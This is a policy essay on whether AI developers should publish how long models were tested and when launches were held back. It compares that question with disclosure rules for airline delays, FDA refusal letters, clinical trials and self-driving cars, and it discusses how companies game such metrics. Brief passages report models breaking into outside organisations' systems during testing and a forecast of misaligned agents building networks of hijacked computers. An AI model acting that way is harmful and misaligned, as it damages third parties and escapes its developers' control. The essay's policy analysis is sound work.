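Suppose a large developer that is listed in the United States and has signed the EU code plans to launch a model on Tuesday 14 March 2028. An outside evaluator has access from 1 to 8 March (eight calendar days, or six business days) and finds that users can get around the safeguards against hacking. The developer postpones the launch, repairs the safeguards and releases the model on 4 April, three weeks late. The model is more capable than its predecessor, so no exemption applies.

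The table shows what would come out if the developer did only what the rules require.

| Rule | What an authority receives | What the public learns about the eight days | What the public learns about the three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The testers' resources and the way the developer decided to proceed, with more on request | Nothing | Nothing |
| California and New York | Confidential summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use | That an outside evaluator was involved | Only the actual release date |
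| Illinois | The same, and a redacted audit report | The same, and any breach of a promise about testing time | The release date, and any breach of a promise about holds |
| White House accord | Nothing it can demand by law | Nothing | Nothing |
| Securities law | The company's filings | Nothing | Possibly that the launch was late, if that is material |

In Europe, the developer might have to explain to the AI Office why six business days were enough when the code gives 20 as an example. It could answer that its own staff had tested the model for months. If the hacking risk was unacceptable on 14 March, the code required the hold, but the public summary could describe the repaired safeguards without mentioning that they had failed.

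An American reader would see a release date of 4 April and a summary of the risk assessment, but nothing to suggest that the developer had planned an earlier launch. An investor might learn slightly more, because the hold moved the launch and some revenue from the first quarter to the second. The company could attribute the shortfall to launch timing if that description was not misleading.

Amodei's wait would not make either fact public. If training had finished on 20 February and the wait had started that day, the developer could still have released the model on 4 April, but its researchers could not have used it to build the next model until at least 20 April.

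If the developer had cancelled the model on 14 March instead, it would not have had to submit a Model Report or publish a transparency report. The AI Office might have known from an earlier notification that the model existed, and state officials might have received a confidential summary of the risks of using it internally, but the public would have had no official document about it.

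## What disclosure rules in other industries have achieved

None of the laws and codes for AI would require a developer to publish how long it tested a model or whether it held one back. Some other American industries have had to report similar facts for years, so there is evidence of what such rules do. Airlines report delays, organisers of clinical trials report their plans and results, and companies testing self-driving cars in California used to report how often a human had to take over. By contrast, until 2025 the public mostly had to rely on drug companies to say why the regulator had turned down their drugs.

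| Regime | Who reports to whom | What they report | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline delays | Large airlines to the Department of Transportation | Scheduled and actual times of each domestic flight | Automatic recorders on some aircraft, and public flight records |
| Drug approvals | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the company and, since 2025, to the public | Why it has not approved a drug | The regulator writes the letter itself |
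| Clinical trials | The trial's sponsor to a public registry | The plan near the start, and the results within a year of completion | Anyone can search the registry, and the FDA can impose fines |
| Self-driving cars | Companies with testing permits to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Until 2026, each time a driver had to take over for safety | Mostly by trusting the company's account |

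### Airline delays

Since September 1987, every airline with at least 1% of domestic passenger revenue has had to report its scheduled and actual flight times. The Department of Transportation's Bureau of Transportation Statistics collects the records, and each month the department ranks airlines by the share of their flights that arrive on time. A flight is late if it reaches the gate 15 minutes or more after its scheduled arrival. The ranking treats a 15-minute delay the same as a three-hour one.

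Until January 1995, the rule did not require airlines to report flights delayed by mechanical problems, according to *Do Firms Game Quality Ratings?* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2010, preliminary draft). This was a large gap because mechanical delays are among those airlines can do most about.

Since November 2002 airlines have also had to report the causes of late arrivals, dividing the minutes of each delay among five categories: the airline itself (for example, maintenance or crew problems), extreme weather, the national aviation system (which includes air traffic control and ordinary bad weather), security, and the late arrival of the same aircraft from its previous flight. This handles mixed causes better than a single "main reason" would. But the airline decides how to divide the minutes, and the last category does not explain why the aircraft was late on its previous flight. If a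 broken part and a missing crew delay a plane for the same half hour, the airline has to choose which cause gets the minutes. An AI developer would face the same choice if its safeguards and servers were both unready over the same period.

The ranking gives airlines a reason to hurry flights that would otherwise be just over the limit. Forbes and colleagues looked for this in about 5.2 million flights by the ten largest airlines between 1994 and 1998, using each plane's landing time to predict its delay at the gate. The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015), a summary of the published study, gives the example of a plane that lands nine minutes late and should need six minutes to taxi. Its predicted delay is 15 minutes, so taxiing one minute faster would make it officially on time.

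In the 2010 draft, airlines without staff bonuses for a good ranking got these borderline flights to the gate faster than other flights. Taxi times were almost 8% shorter for flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes than for those with a predicted delay under 10 minutes. They were also shorter than for flights with much longer delays, even though those passengers had more reason to want help.

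The effect was larger at Continental Airlines, which had the worst average ranking in 1994. In February 1995, Continental began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month it ranked in the top five. While the bonus programme ran, taxi times were 13% shorter for flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes and 15% shorter for those with a predicted delay of 16 to 17 minutes.

The average taxi time was only 5.5 minutes, so even a 15% reduction saved less than a minute. But the simulations in the draft suggest that this behaviour improved Continental's ranking by at least one place in more than half of the months after the bonus began. A reader could easily have mistaken the higher ranking for a sign that the airline was better run.

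The American Economic Association reports that bonuses seemed to produce this behaviour at some airlines but not others, possibly in part because Continental had introduced other reforms. It is unclear how much harm the practice did. When two planes landed at the same moment, hurrying the borderline one did not slow the other, although the extra effort may have hurt other flights.

Some of the apparent improvement could have been false reporting. Airlines could record arrival times by hand or with an automatic device on the aircraft, and an employee recording by hand could report a 15-minute delay as 14. In the draft's data, recorded delays clustered at multiples of five minutes, as expected from rounding, except that the cluster near 15 was at 14. That could reflect rounding, lying or real effort by ground staff.

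The evidence on whether employees misreported delays is mixed. If they were falsifying the manual records, the pattern should have been concentrated in particular aircraft at Continental and TWA, which used both manual and automatic recording, but an early analysis did not find this. According to a later summary of the research on Grantome, a grants database, manipulation around the threshold was correlated with whether an airline recorded delays manually or automatically. That makes misreporting more plausible, but a correlation between airlines doesn't prove it. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe explain in their *Online Appendix to “Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices”* that they had to work out for themselves which aircraft had the automatic device. The question would have been much easier to settle if the public records had identified the recording method for each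 flight.

Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) point out in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets* that airlines can also improve their punctuality records by scheduling more time for each flight, because they choose the arrival times against which the department measures them. This practice is called schedule padding. Suppose a flight leaves on time and takes 136 minutes from gate to gate. It arrives 16 minutes late if the airline scheduled 120 minutes, but only 11 minutes late, and officially on time, if the airline scheduled 125. Longer schedules can also have innocent causes, such as busier airports, so a longer schedule alone does not show that an airline is gaming the ranking.

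AI developers could pad their planned release dates more easily than airlines can pad their schedules, because planned release dates are usually private. An airline has to publish its schedule, where customers can see that a competitor's flight is quicker, and the extra minutes tie up its aircraft and crews.

The EU code's example of 20 business days could have a similar effect to the 15-minute limit if it became a public pass mark. A developer at 18 days would have a strong reason to add two more, while one at 20 would have no reason to continue, and one that could manage only five might not bother to reach ten. Researchers were able to detect the behaviour in the airline data because the data include the actual minutes, but publishing only whether a developer reached 20 days would hide it.

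The airline statistics themselves would not carry over to AI developers. Airlines report roughly 500,000 flights a month, so bad luck averages out in a ranking. A developer may release only a handful of major models a year, so one postponed launch would greatly change its record.

### Letters that refuse a drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to apply to the FDA. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA first has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then aims to finish a standard review in ten months, or a priority review in six. The company knows the target date in advance and often tells investors, but it can't choose the date itself, as an airline or an AI developer can.

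These clocks measure how quickly the regulator works but are a poor guide to how carefully, because the FDA gives priority reviews more attention and resources. Six months of priority review may involve as much work as ten months of standard review.

When the FDA declines to approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. For many years these letters were confidential unless the company chose to release them. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which has to publish its reasons.

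The confidential letters made it possible to test how much companies disclose when they can choose. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) compared the letters with the companies' press releases, both of which the researchers could read from inside the FDA. It covered all 61 complete response letters that the FDA's drug centre had initially issued for new drugs between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 concerned applications for conventional drugs and 13 concerned biological products, according to *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015). Lurie and colleagues broke each letter and press release into separate statements on seven subjects, then checked which of the FDA's statements had a match in the company's release.

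Drug companies disclosed few of the FDA's reasons for declining to approve their products. According to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason for* (2015), their press releases matched only 14% of the statements in the FDA's letters. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) adds that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and that the releases for another 21% matched nothing in the letter. For about 24 of the 61 letters, then, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from press releases.

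A low match rate alone isn't damning, because press releases are short and nobody would expect one to repeat every technical complaint about a factory or a label. The omissions about deaths are much harder to excuse. AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?* reports that seven letters pointed to high mortality among trial participants, and only one of the press releases mentioned it. The researchers concluded that press releases are "incomplete substitutes" for the letters.

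Companies disclosed even less when the FDA turned an application away before reviewing it. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals. Applicants had made only 16 of them public and had disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons (5%). Most of the reasons (84.5%) concerned scientific deficiencies rather than clerical matters.

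The findings did not quickly change the rules. Herder (2018) noted that the FDA's transparency initiatives still covered only drugs that it approved. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, all for drugs it had later approved. That September it released 89 more, including letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and said it would publish future letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters.

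The second batch was the more important change because a collection limited to drugs that were eventually approved would give a misleading picture of why the FDA refuses drugs. Similarly, a count of holds based on system cards would miss every cancelled model.

Publishing the FDA's refusal letters works because the company did not write them. AI has no equivalent yet. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, decided to hold it back, and chose what to say about the decision. The closest thing to an FDA letter is an external evaluator's report to the developer, but the evaluator cannot stop a release. Signatories of the EU code must keep records of their decisions, but they write those records themselves.

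A drug company usually wants to play down a refusal, whereas an AI developer may want credit for a hold. The drug studies are good evidence that voluntary announcements leave out a lot, but they don't show in which direction AI developers' announcements are misleading.

### Clinical trials

Clinical trial registration is the closest parallel to a register of planned AI releases. The organisation or person in charge of a trial enters its design and expected dates in a public registry around the time the trial starts. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. American law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists even if its results are disappointing and nobody publishes them.

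The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 also requires sponsors of many trials to post results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the "primary completion date", which is the date of the last participant's final visit for measuring the trial's main outcome. This definition leaves less room for choice than "the end of the trial", which could mean the last visit of any kind or the day the analysis ended.

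Sponsors and researchers argued for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a detailed regulation known as the Final Rule took effect in 2017. Earlier studies had found very low compliance. In one from 2015, only 13.4% of the trials judged highly likely to fall under the law had posted results within 12 months. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre explain in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* that these studies inevitably included trials the law did not cover, because the registry lacked the information needed to exclude them.

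Their own study, published in *The Lancet* in 2020, was the first to assess compliance with the Final Rule. They downloaded all 316,342 trials in the registry and used software to apply the rule's criteria to each one. They left out trials with official permission to report late, and gave sponsors the benefit of the doubt where information was missing. By September 2019, 4,209 trials should have reported results.

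| Outcome by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted within the one-year limit | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The median trial submitted its results 424 days after completion, 59 days late. Submissions rose sharply as the deadline approached, so the law seemed to influence many sponsors even though most missed the deadline.

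After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-commercial sponsors had, so commercial secrecy does not explain who complied. The odds for sponsors with the most registered trials were almost 12 times those for sponsors with the fewest. Trials run by the US government had the lowest compliance, at 31.4%. Sponsors with staff and procedures for reporting presumably found it easier. The large AI developers could afford such staff, so a lack of administrative capacity would be a poor excuse for them.

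The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019. They found no public record of the FDA taking any enforcement action under the Final Rule. An FDA analyst had told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance without legal action.

The FDA has done slightly more since. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to send at least 250 preliminary warnings a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA agreed to make the preliminary warnings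 public but refused to commit to fines. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement still listed eight formal notices and no fines.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. According to the FDA (2026), an internal analysis found no results for 29.6% of the studies that very probably had to report them. That is lower than the 36.2% found in 2019, but the FDA may have selected its studies differently, so the two figures don't show that reporting improved. The agency also said that sponsors often fail to disclose negative results, which makes successful trials look more common than they are.

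Registration has still made missing reports easier to find. Because the registry is public and its entries follow a standard format, three researchers could identify thousands of missing reports and set up a website that names the sponsor of each overdue trial. Sponsors are also legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a sponsor that enters the wrong completion date can't easily use the mistake as a defence. Nobody can find missing AI releases this way, because a launch that doesn't happen leaves no entry.

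AI developers would find it easier than trial sponsors to keep something off a register. A trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, who all know it exists, and journals can refuse to publish it if the sponsor did not register it in time. A developer can train and cancel a model with only its own staff involved, and doesn't need a journal's approval to launch one. An AI register would therefore need a way to find missing entries and a regulator willing to act on them.

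### Self-driving cars in California

Under California's rules for self-driving cars, companies decided for themselves what to count. From 2014, companies testing the cars on public roads had to report "disengagements" to the DMV every year, along with the miles they had driven. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition. A disengagement was a deactivation of the self-driving mode after a failure of the technology, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

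A failure that the car detects is fairly clear. But a driver who takes over near a cyclist can't know what the car would have done, and the company has to decide afterwards whether safety required the takeover. Suppose two companies test equally good cars for 100,000 miles each, and each company's drivers take over 100 times. One company reports all 100 takeovers. The other studies its recordings, concludes that the car would have coped in 90 cases, and reports ten. The first company's reported rate is one disengagement per 1,000 miles, and the second's is one per 10,000.

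A company testing on quiet suburban streets would also probably have fewer disengagements than one testing in the middle of San Francisco, whatever the quality of its cars. And because every early intervention could count against a company, it had a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, even though drivers should intervene early during a test.

Even the California DMV was inconsistent about the definition of a disengagement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. But the text in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covers only failures and safety interventions. Companies could therefore honestly disagree about what to report.

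The reports also left out much of the driving, including simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and any driving done under a permit for commercial deployment. A company's most mature service could therefore disappear from the figures just as it began carrying the public. Holders of testing permits drove a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

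In February 2026, the California DMV published the last annual reports under the old rules and warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But a table that lists miles beside disengagements encourages readers to divide one by the other and rank companies by the result. A published list of AI testing times would encourage similar rankings, even with a warning.

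The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that abolished disengagement reports. It had concluded that the reports gave little information about safety, because drivers often took over for routine reasons. The industry had argued for this change and had an obvious interest in ending a measure that made its cars look unreliable, but its argument was sound. The new rules require companies to report more kinds of events than before.

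| New report | What triggers it | Who decides whether it counts |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | The company, which has to identify the malfunction |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it | The company, but the event is visible to others |
| Hard braking during tests | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | The car's instruments |
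| Crash | The crash meets the federal reporting standard | The company, under federal definitions |

Companies also have to report the miles they drive each month. They use a standard electronic form with defined fields and units, and for several of the new measures they must file a report even if nothing happened. Otherwise, nobody could tell a company with no failures from one that forgot to report them.

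The new measures relate more closely to actual harm. The Assembly's paper cites research showing that 58% of crashes involving self-driving cars in the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions, which sudden braking can cause. According to the paper, the DMV had known about immobilised cars only from news reports and social media.

The more precise reporting rules require less explanation than the DMV originally proposed. It had wanted companies to describe the factors behind each braking event and what they had done about it, but dropped this after complaints that staff would have to review every event by hand. The DMV now asks for the type of object that made the car brake, and can request more information about a particular incident.

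The braking limit could also create the same problem as the 15-minute threshold. A company could adjust its software to brake just below the limit, which might make the ride smoother or make the car stop slightly too late. The rules are so new that there is little evidence yet of how companies respond. Reports of system failures still depend on a company's judgement about why its driver took over, so that part of the old problem remains.

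The state has also expanded what it can do with the information. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it did so sparingly. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department can now also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Companies know that a regulator with only a drastic penalty may hesitate to use it.

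Reports also need some outside check, because even a careful definition of a crash can't stop a company from misrepresenting one. In October 2023 a car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging began.

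For AI, the dates in an access window are like the braking measurements, while active testing time and the reason for a hold are more like disengagements. Two developers with the same facts could honestly report different numbers.

### When disclosure changes conduct

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil use the term "targeted transparency" for rules that make companies publish specific facts to achieve a specific public purpose. In their account, people must receive the information when they can use it, must understand it, and must change what they do because of it. The company must then notice the change and respond by improving. If any step fails, the company may publish everything the law requires without improving.

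Hygiene grades in restaurant windows fit the chain well. Diners see the grade at the door, understand it immediately and can eat somewhere else, so a restaurant with a poor grade loses money until it cleans its kitchen. Clinical trial results fit much less well. A patient whose doctor never saw the results of an unfavourable trial doesn't know that anything is missing, so the sponsor loses no business by withholding them, which makes penalties more important.

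Disclosed information can also do harm when people use it. From the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" on heart surgery, which gave death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In a 2003 study, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly patients in those states with similar patients in other states, before and after publication began.

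Patients became better matched with hospitals, which was part of the intended effect. But doctors and hospitals also avoided very ill patients, whose deaths would have hurt their figures. The adjustment for illness did not prevent this, because doctors can see signs of risk that the published formula leaves out. Forbes and colleagues cite this avoidance as a precedent for the airlines' behaviour. Overall, Dranove and his co-authors found that costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

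Selection of this kind is a greater worry for AI than the equivalent of cutting a minute from taxi time. If long tests and few holds made developers look good, a developer could invite the evaluators least likely to find problems, or release a risky new model as a series of modest updates. Either choice would improve the published record without making the public safer.

Even so, the evidence does not support abandoning disclosure. Lederman, Forbes and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, summarise earlier research on hospitals, schools and restaurants as showing that such programmes improve quality but also lead organisations to game them. Which effect is larger depends heavily on whether the easiest way to improve the figure also improves the product. Restaurants can improve their hygiene scores by cleaning their kitchens, which makes the food safer, but hospitals can improve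 their figures by turning away sick patients, without providing better care. Giving evaluators longer access to a model can improve the product only if they get a usable version and the developer has time to act on what they find.

It is also uncertain who would use the information about AI. Someone choosing a chatbot will probably not look up how many days METR had to test it. A bank or hospital buying access for thousands of employees might, and so might an insurer. The EU's AI Office could use the figures to decide which Model Reports to question. These readers have time to look beyond a headline number, and some of them can demand an explanation. Airline managers cared about their ranking because newspapers printed it every month, but for AI, a few buyers and officials who ask difficult questions could have more influence than a public ranking.

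## Arguments for and against publishing testing times and holds

The case for requiring developers to publish these facts has four premises:

- the public bears part of the risk when a developer releases a model
- testing times and holds tell outsiders something about that risk
- publishing them would make developers more careful or help other people make better decisions
- the benefit would be greater than the cost

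Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, want developers to disclose much more about the models they use internally, but their list of questions for developers doesn't include how long testing took or whether a launch was held back. Amodei wants a law built on five principles, but as *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) summarizes them, the only duty to publish concerns serious incidents caused by a model. Much of their reasoning also applies to testing times and holds, but they might not agree to extend it that way.

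### Who bears the risk

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into the systems of outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Those organisations had not agreed to take part in any tests. But the break-ins happened during testing, so they are better evidence of danger to the public from development than from releases.

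The argument depends more on forecasts for the most severe harms. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

One could answer that developers already have a reason to test carefully, because victims can sue them. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doesn't think it is enough, and thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One reason to doubt that lawsuits are enough is that a disaster of the kind Amodei describes might cost more than even one of the richest developers could pay. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

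Testing times and holds are only weak evidence about these risks, which limits how much good publication could do.

### How publication could change conduct

Customers, investors and job candidates could pressure developers that test too little. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. Published testing times would give these groups something specific to cite. thezvi likes this kind of pressure but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals an exaggerated idea of the practice's importance.

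Investors, however, could push for shorter testing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A shareholder who took that warning seriously might see a long testing period as a waste of time.

Publication could also help employees who want more time for testing. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told staff to take the time they needed, and the model turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared.

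The safety team got its extra time because the chief executive agreed. With a less patient chief executive, the team could have pointed out that the company would soon have to publish dates showing that it had launched within days of a warning. Charnock and colleagues write that transparency reassures safety teams and board members, and they cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Publishing dates would plausibly strengthen the safety team's position, but neither the Claude case nor the audit research is a direct test of this.

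Regulators could use testing times to decide which releases to question, but developers can report the times to them confidentially. Publication lets outsiders check on the regulator, as researchers did when they used the public clinical trial registry to show that the FDA was not enforcing its reporting deadlines. It also informs legislators and officials who cannot demand the records.

Publishing testing times could also let developers see whether their rivals are cutting tests. Suppose two developers would each prefer to test for four weeks if the other does too, but each most fears testing for four weeks while the other launches after one. If neither knows what the other is doing, both may cut their testing to avoid that outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable information about the other side can solve it. Amodei made a similar argument in September about safety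 practices in general. He expected voluntary standards to work better if evaluators inside each company could verify that it was following them.

Publishing testing times and holds doesn't help if each developer would rather launch early whatever its rival does. Only a rule or a penalty would then change their behaviour. Publication could even make things worse. Charnock and colleagues warn of "marginal risk arguments", in which a developer defends its own practices by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones. For example, a developer that tests for ten days could cite a rival that tests for five.

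It is hard to say whether these benefits would outweigh the effort and expense. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse how much time, staff or money their proposed reports would require, and most of the possible benefits are based on predictions about how people would react. The answer therefore depends largely on how serious the objections are.

### Figures that become targets

If outsiders judge developers by a published figure, developers will try to improve the figure. thezvi worries about this with the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory. He doesn't know how to specify a report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game if they decided to. A testing time is even easier to game than a report. A developer can leave a finished model idle for two weeks, much as airlines pad their schedules, or give evaluators early access to a version that is barely worth testing.

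*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry comment on the second draft of the EU code, names no author and is in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. It objects to asking developers to commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours, arguing that this would lock in current methods of assessing risk instead of encouraging better ones, such as automated red-teaming. Publishing testing times could have the same effect, because a developer that used automation to do four weeks' work in one would appear to have become less careful.

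The best reply is that some ways of padding testing times would be a serious burden on the developer. Amodei considers even a six-week delay very substantial, and leaving a finished model idle for two weeks to improve a reported figure would be a third of that. Giving testers early access to a poor version is much less of a burden, so developers are more likely to do that, but readers could spot it if the developer had to give separate dates for each version. Rules that set no pass mark would also help. These measures would not stop a determined developer. They also would not help a developer whose automation really had made testing faster unless readers looked at the list of tests as well.

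### Punished caution and rewarded theatre

Publishing holds might discourage developers from looking for reasons to hold a model back. Charnock and colleagues cite METR for a similar concern about internal governance, that pressure to disclose could make developers reluctant to examine their own practices closely. A manager who knew a bad result would lead to a public hold might schedule fewer tests just before launch, or avoid recording a launch date.

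Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential in such cases, which can make companies more open to scrutiny. Another reply is that the stigma would fade if every developer had to publish every hold, including those caused by a shortage of servers. Customers would then see that delays are common and pay less attention to any single one. But this would work only if most developers complied.

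A Tech Trenches post raises the opposite concern, that developers will get credit for holds that do them little harm. It points out that Anthropic first disclosed the delay to pre-training in its prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors, and then presented it on 30 November as safety leadership. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and indicated that it would not slow down alone. A company has reason to make a delay look like a small sacrifice when it is selling shares and a large one when it is campaigning for a law.

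Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It objects that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. This is a good argument against relying on announcements but a weaker one against a duty to report, because a register of planned releases would make it harder to invent or exaggerate a delay.

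### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made news, and concluded that "the market did not read six weeks as a cost". If that is right, developers have less reason to fear that publishing a hold will lower their share price, but they also have more reason to stage a hold to raise it.

The 7% figure covers only part of the day. The morning price below comes from finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026), and the other prices come from *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article about the shares.

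| Time | Price | Change from Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Low on Wednesday 25 November | $73.85 | |
| Close on Friday 27 November | $91.88 | |
| Opening on Monday 30 November | $96.71 | +5.3% |
| About 11 a.m. in New York | $99.07 | +7.8% |
| Monday's high | $108.99 | +18.6% |
| Monday's close | $106.45 | +15.9% |

Before the essay came out, the shares had already gained 24% between Wednesday's low and Friday's close, including about 11% on Friday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

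Purchases by index funds make Monday's rise especially hard to interpret. Funds that copy MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay, and they usually buy close to when a company joins so that their returns match the index. Asianet Newsable reported in *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, published after the company's first day on the stock market, that Anthropic was due to join at the close of trading on 30 November.

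There is no simple way to subtract the effect of these purchases. Traders knew about them more than a week in advance and could have bought shares early to sell to the funds, which might explain part of Friday's rise. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a gain either. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

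*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions reports that day of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption, and speculation that the company's November revenue had beaten expectations. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index dominated by technology companies, rose 1.45% the same day, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported. Investors had known since October that Anthropic was delaying pre-training by more than a month, so they could have reacted to that weeks earlier. The move to January and the pause on releases were newer.

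If everything else that day would have raised the shares by 10%, the essay increased the gain by about six percentage points, but if everything else would have raised them by 20%, the essay reduced it by about four. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Tech Trenches admits that it can't separate the essay's effect from that of the index purchases, so it can't conclude that investors saw no harm in the delay. Finding out would require many announcements of holds, made on days when less was going on.

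### Launch plans and unfixed weaknesses

Developers have good reason to keep launch dates private, because a rival that knows them can bring its own launch forward or cut its prices in advance. Charnock and colleagues give the similar example of a competitor learning about a new training run well before release. The industry comment on the EU code also includes a request to remove technical details that could be trade secrets, such as how a model's design departs from standard practice.

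A launch date loses most of its commercial value after the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive facts to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. That would work for most holds, though rivals could still use a series of old dates to work out how long a developer usually takes to launch a finished model.

An announcement could also help attackers. If a developer says it is postponing a model because users can get around its safeguards against use for hacking, people may try the same methods on its current models, which may have similar safeguards. Anthropic took a small risk of this kind when it told investors that it was strengthening its protection against theft of model weights. Thieves could learn from this that the company wanted better protection, but not where the existing protection was weak.

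Charnock and colleagues distinguish between disclosing how a developer trains a model to behave well, which generally reveals no specific weakness, and disclosing the particular filters and monitors it uses, which might. For holds, this suggests announcing only a broad reason at first, such as "safeguards against misuse", and withholding the details until the developer has fixed the problem. Constantin reports that Amodei wrote in the November essay that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An attacker learns very little from this because Anthropic had already fixed the issues. Delaying the details is harder to justify when a developer can't fix a weakness for a long time, because the delay also keeps customers from learning about it.

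Publishing testing times on the day of release would reveal little to rivals, who by then know that the model exists, and the dates on which METR had access don't show anyone how to misuse it.

### Numbers without context

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* warns that people may misinterpret some figures because developers have no standard way of tracking and reporting them. Its example is the computing power used to run a model, but testing time has the same problem.

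A short testing time can mislead readers if it is published alone. Anthropic has disclosed that it ran a 24-hour period of alignment tests before it allowed wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. The company also studied the model during the weeks of internal use that followed, but someone who saw only the 24-hour figure might think it had tested one of its most dangerous models for a single day. Charnock and colleagues cite the 24 hours as an example of useful disclosure and treat it as one concrete step among a company's other safety measures.

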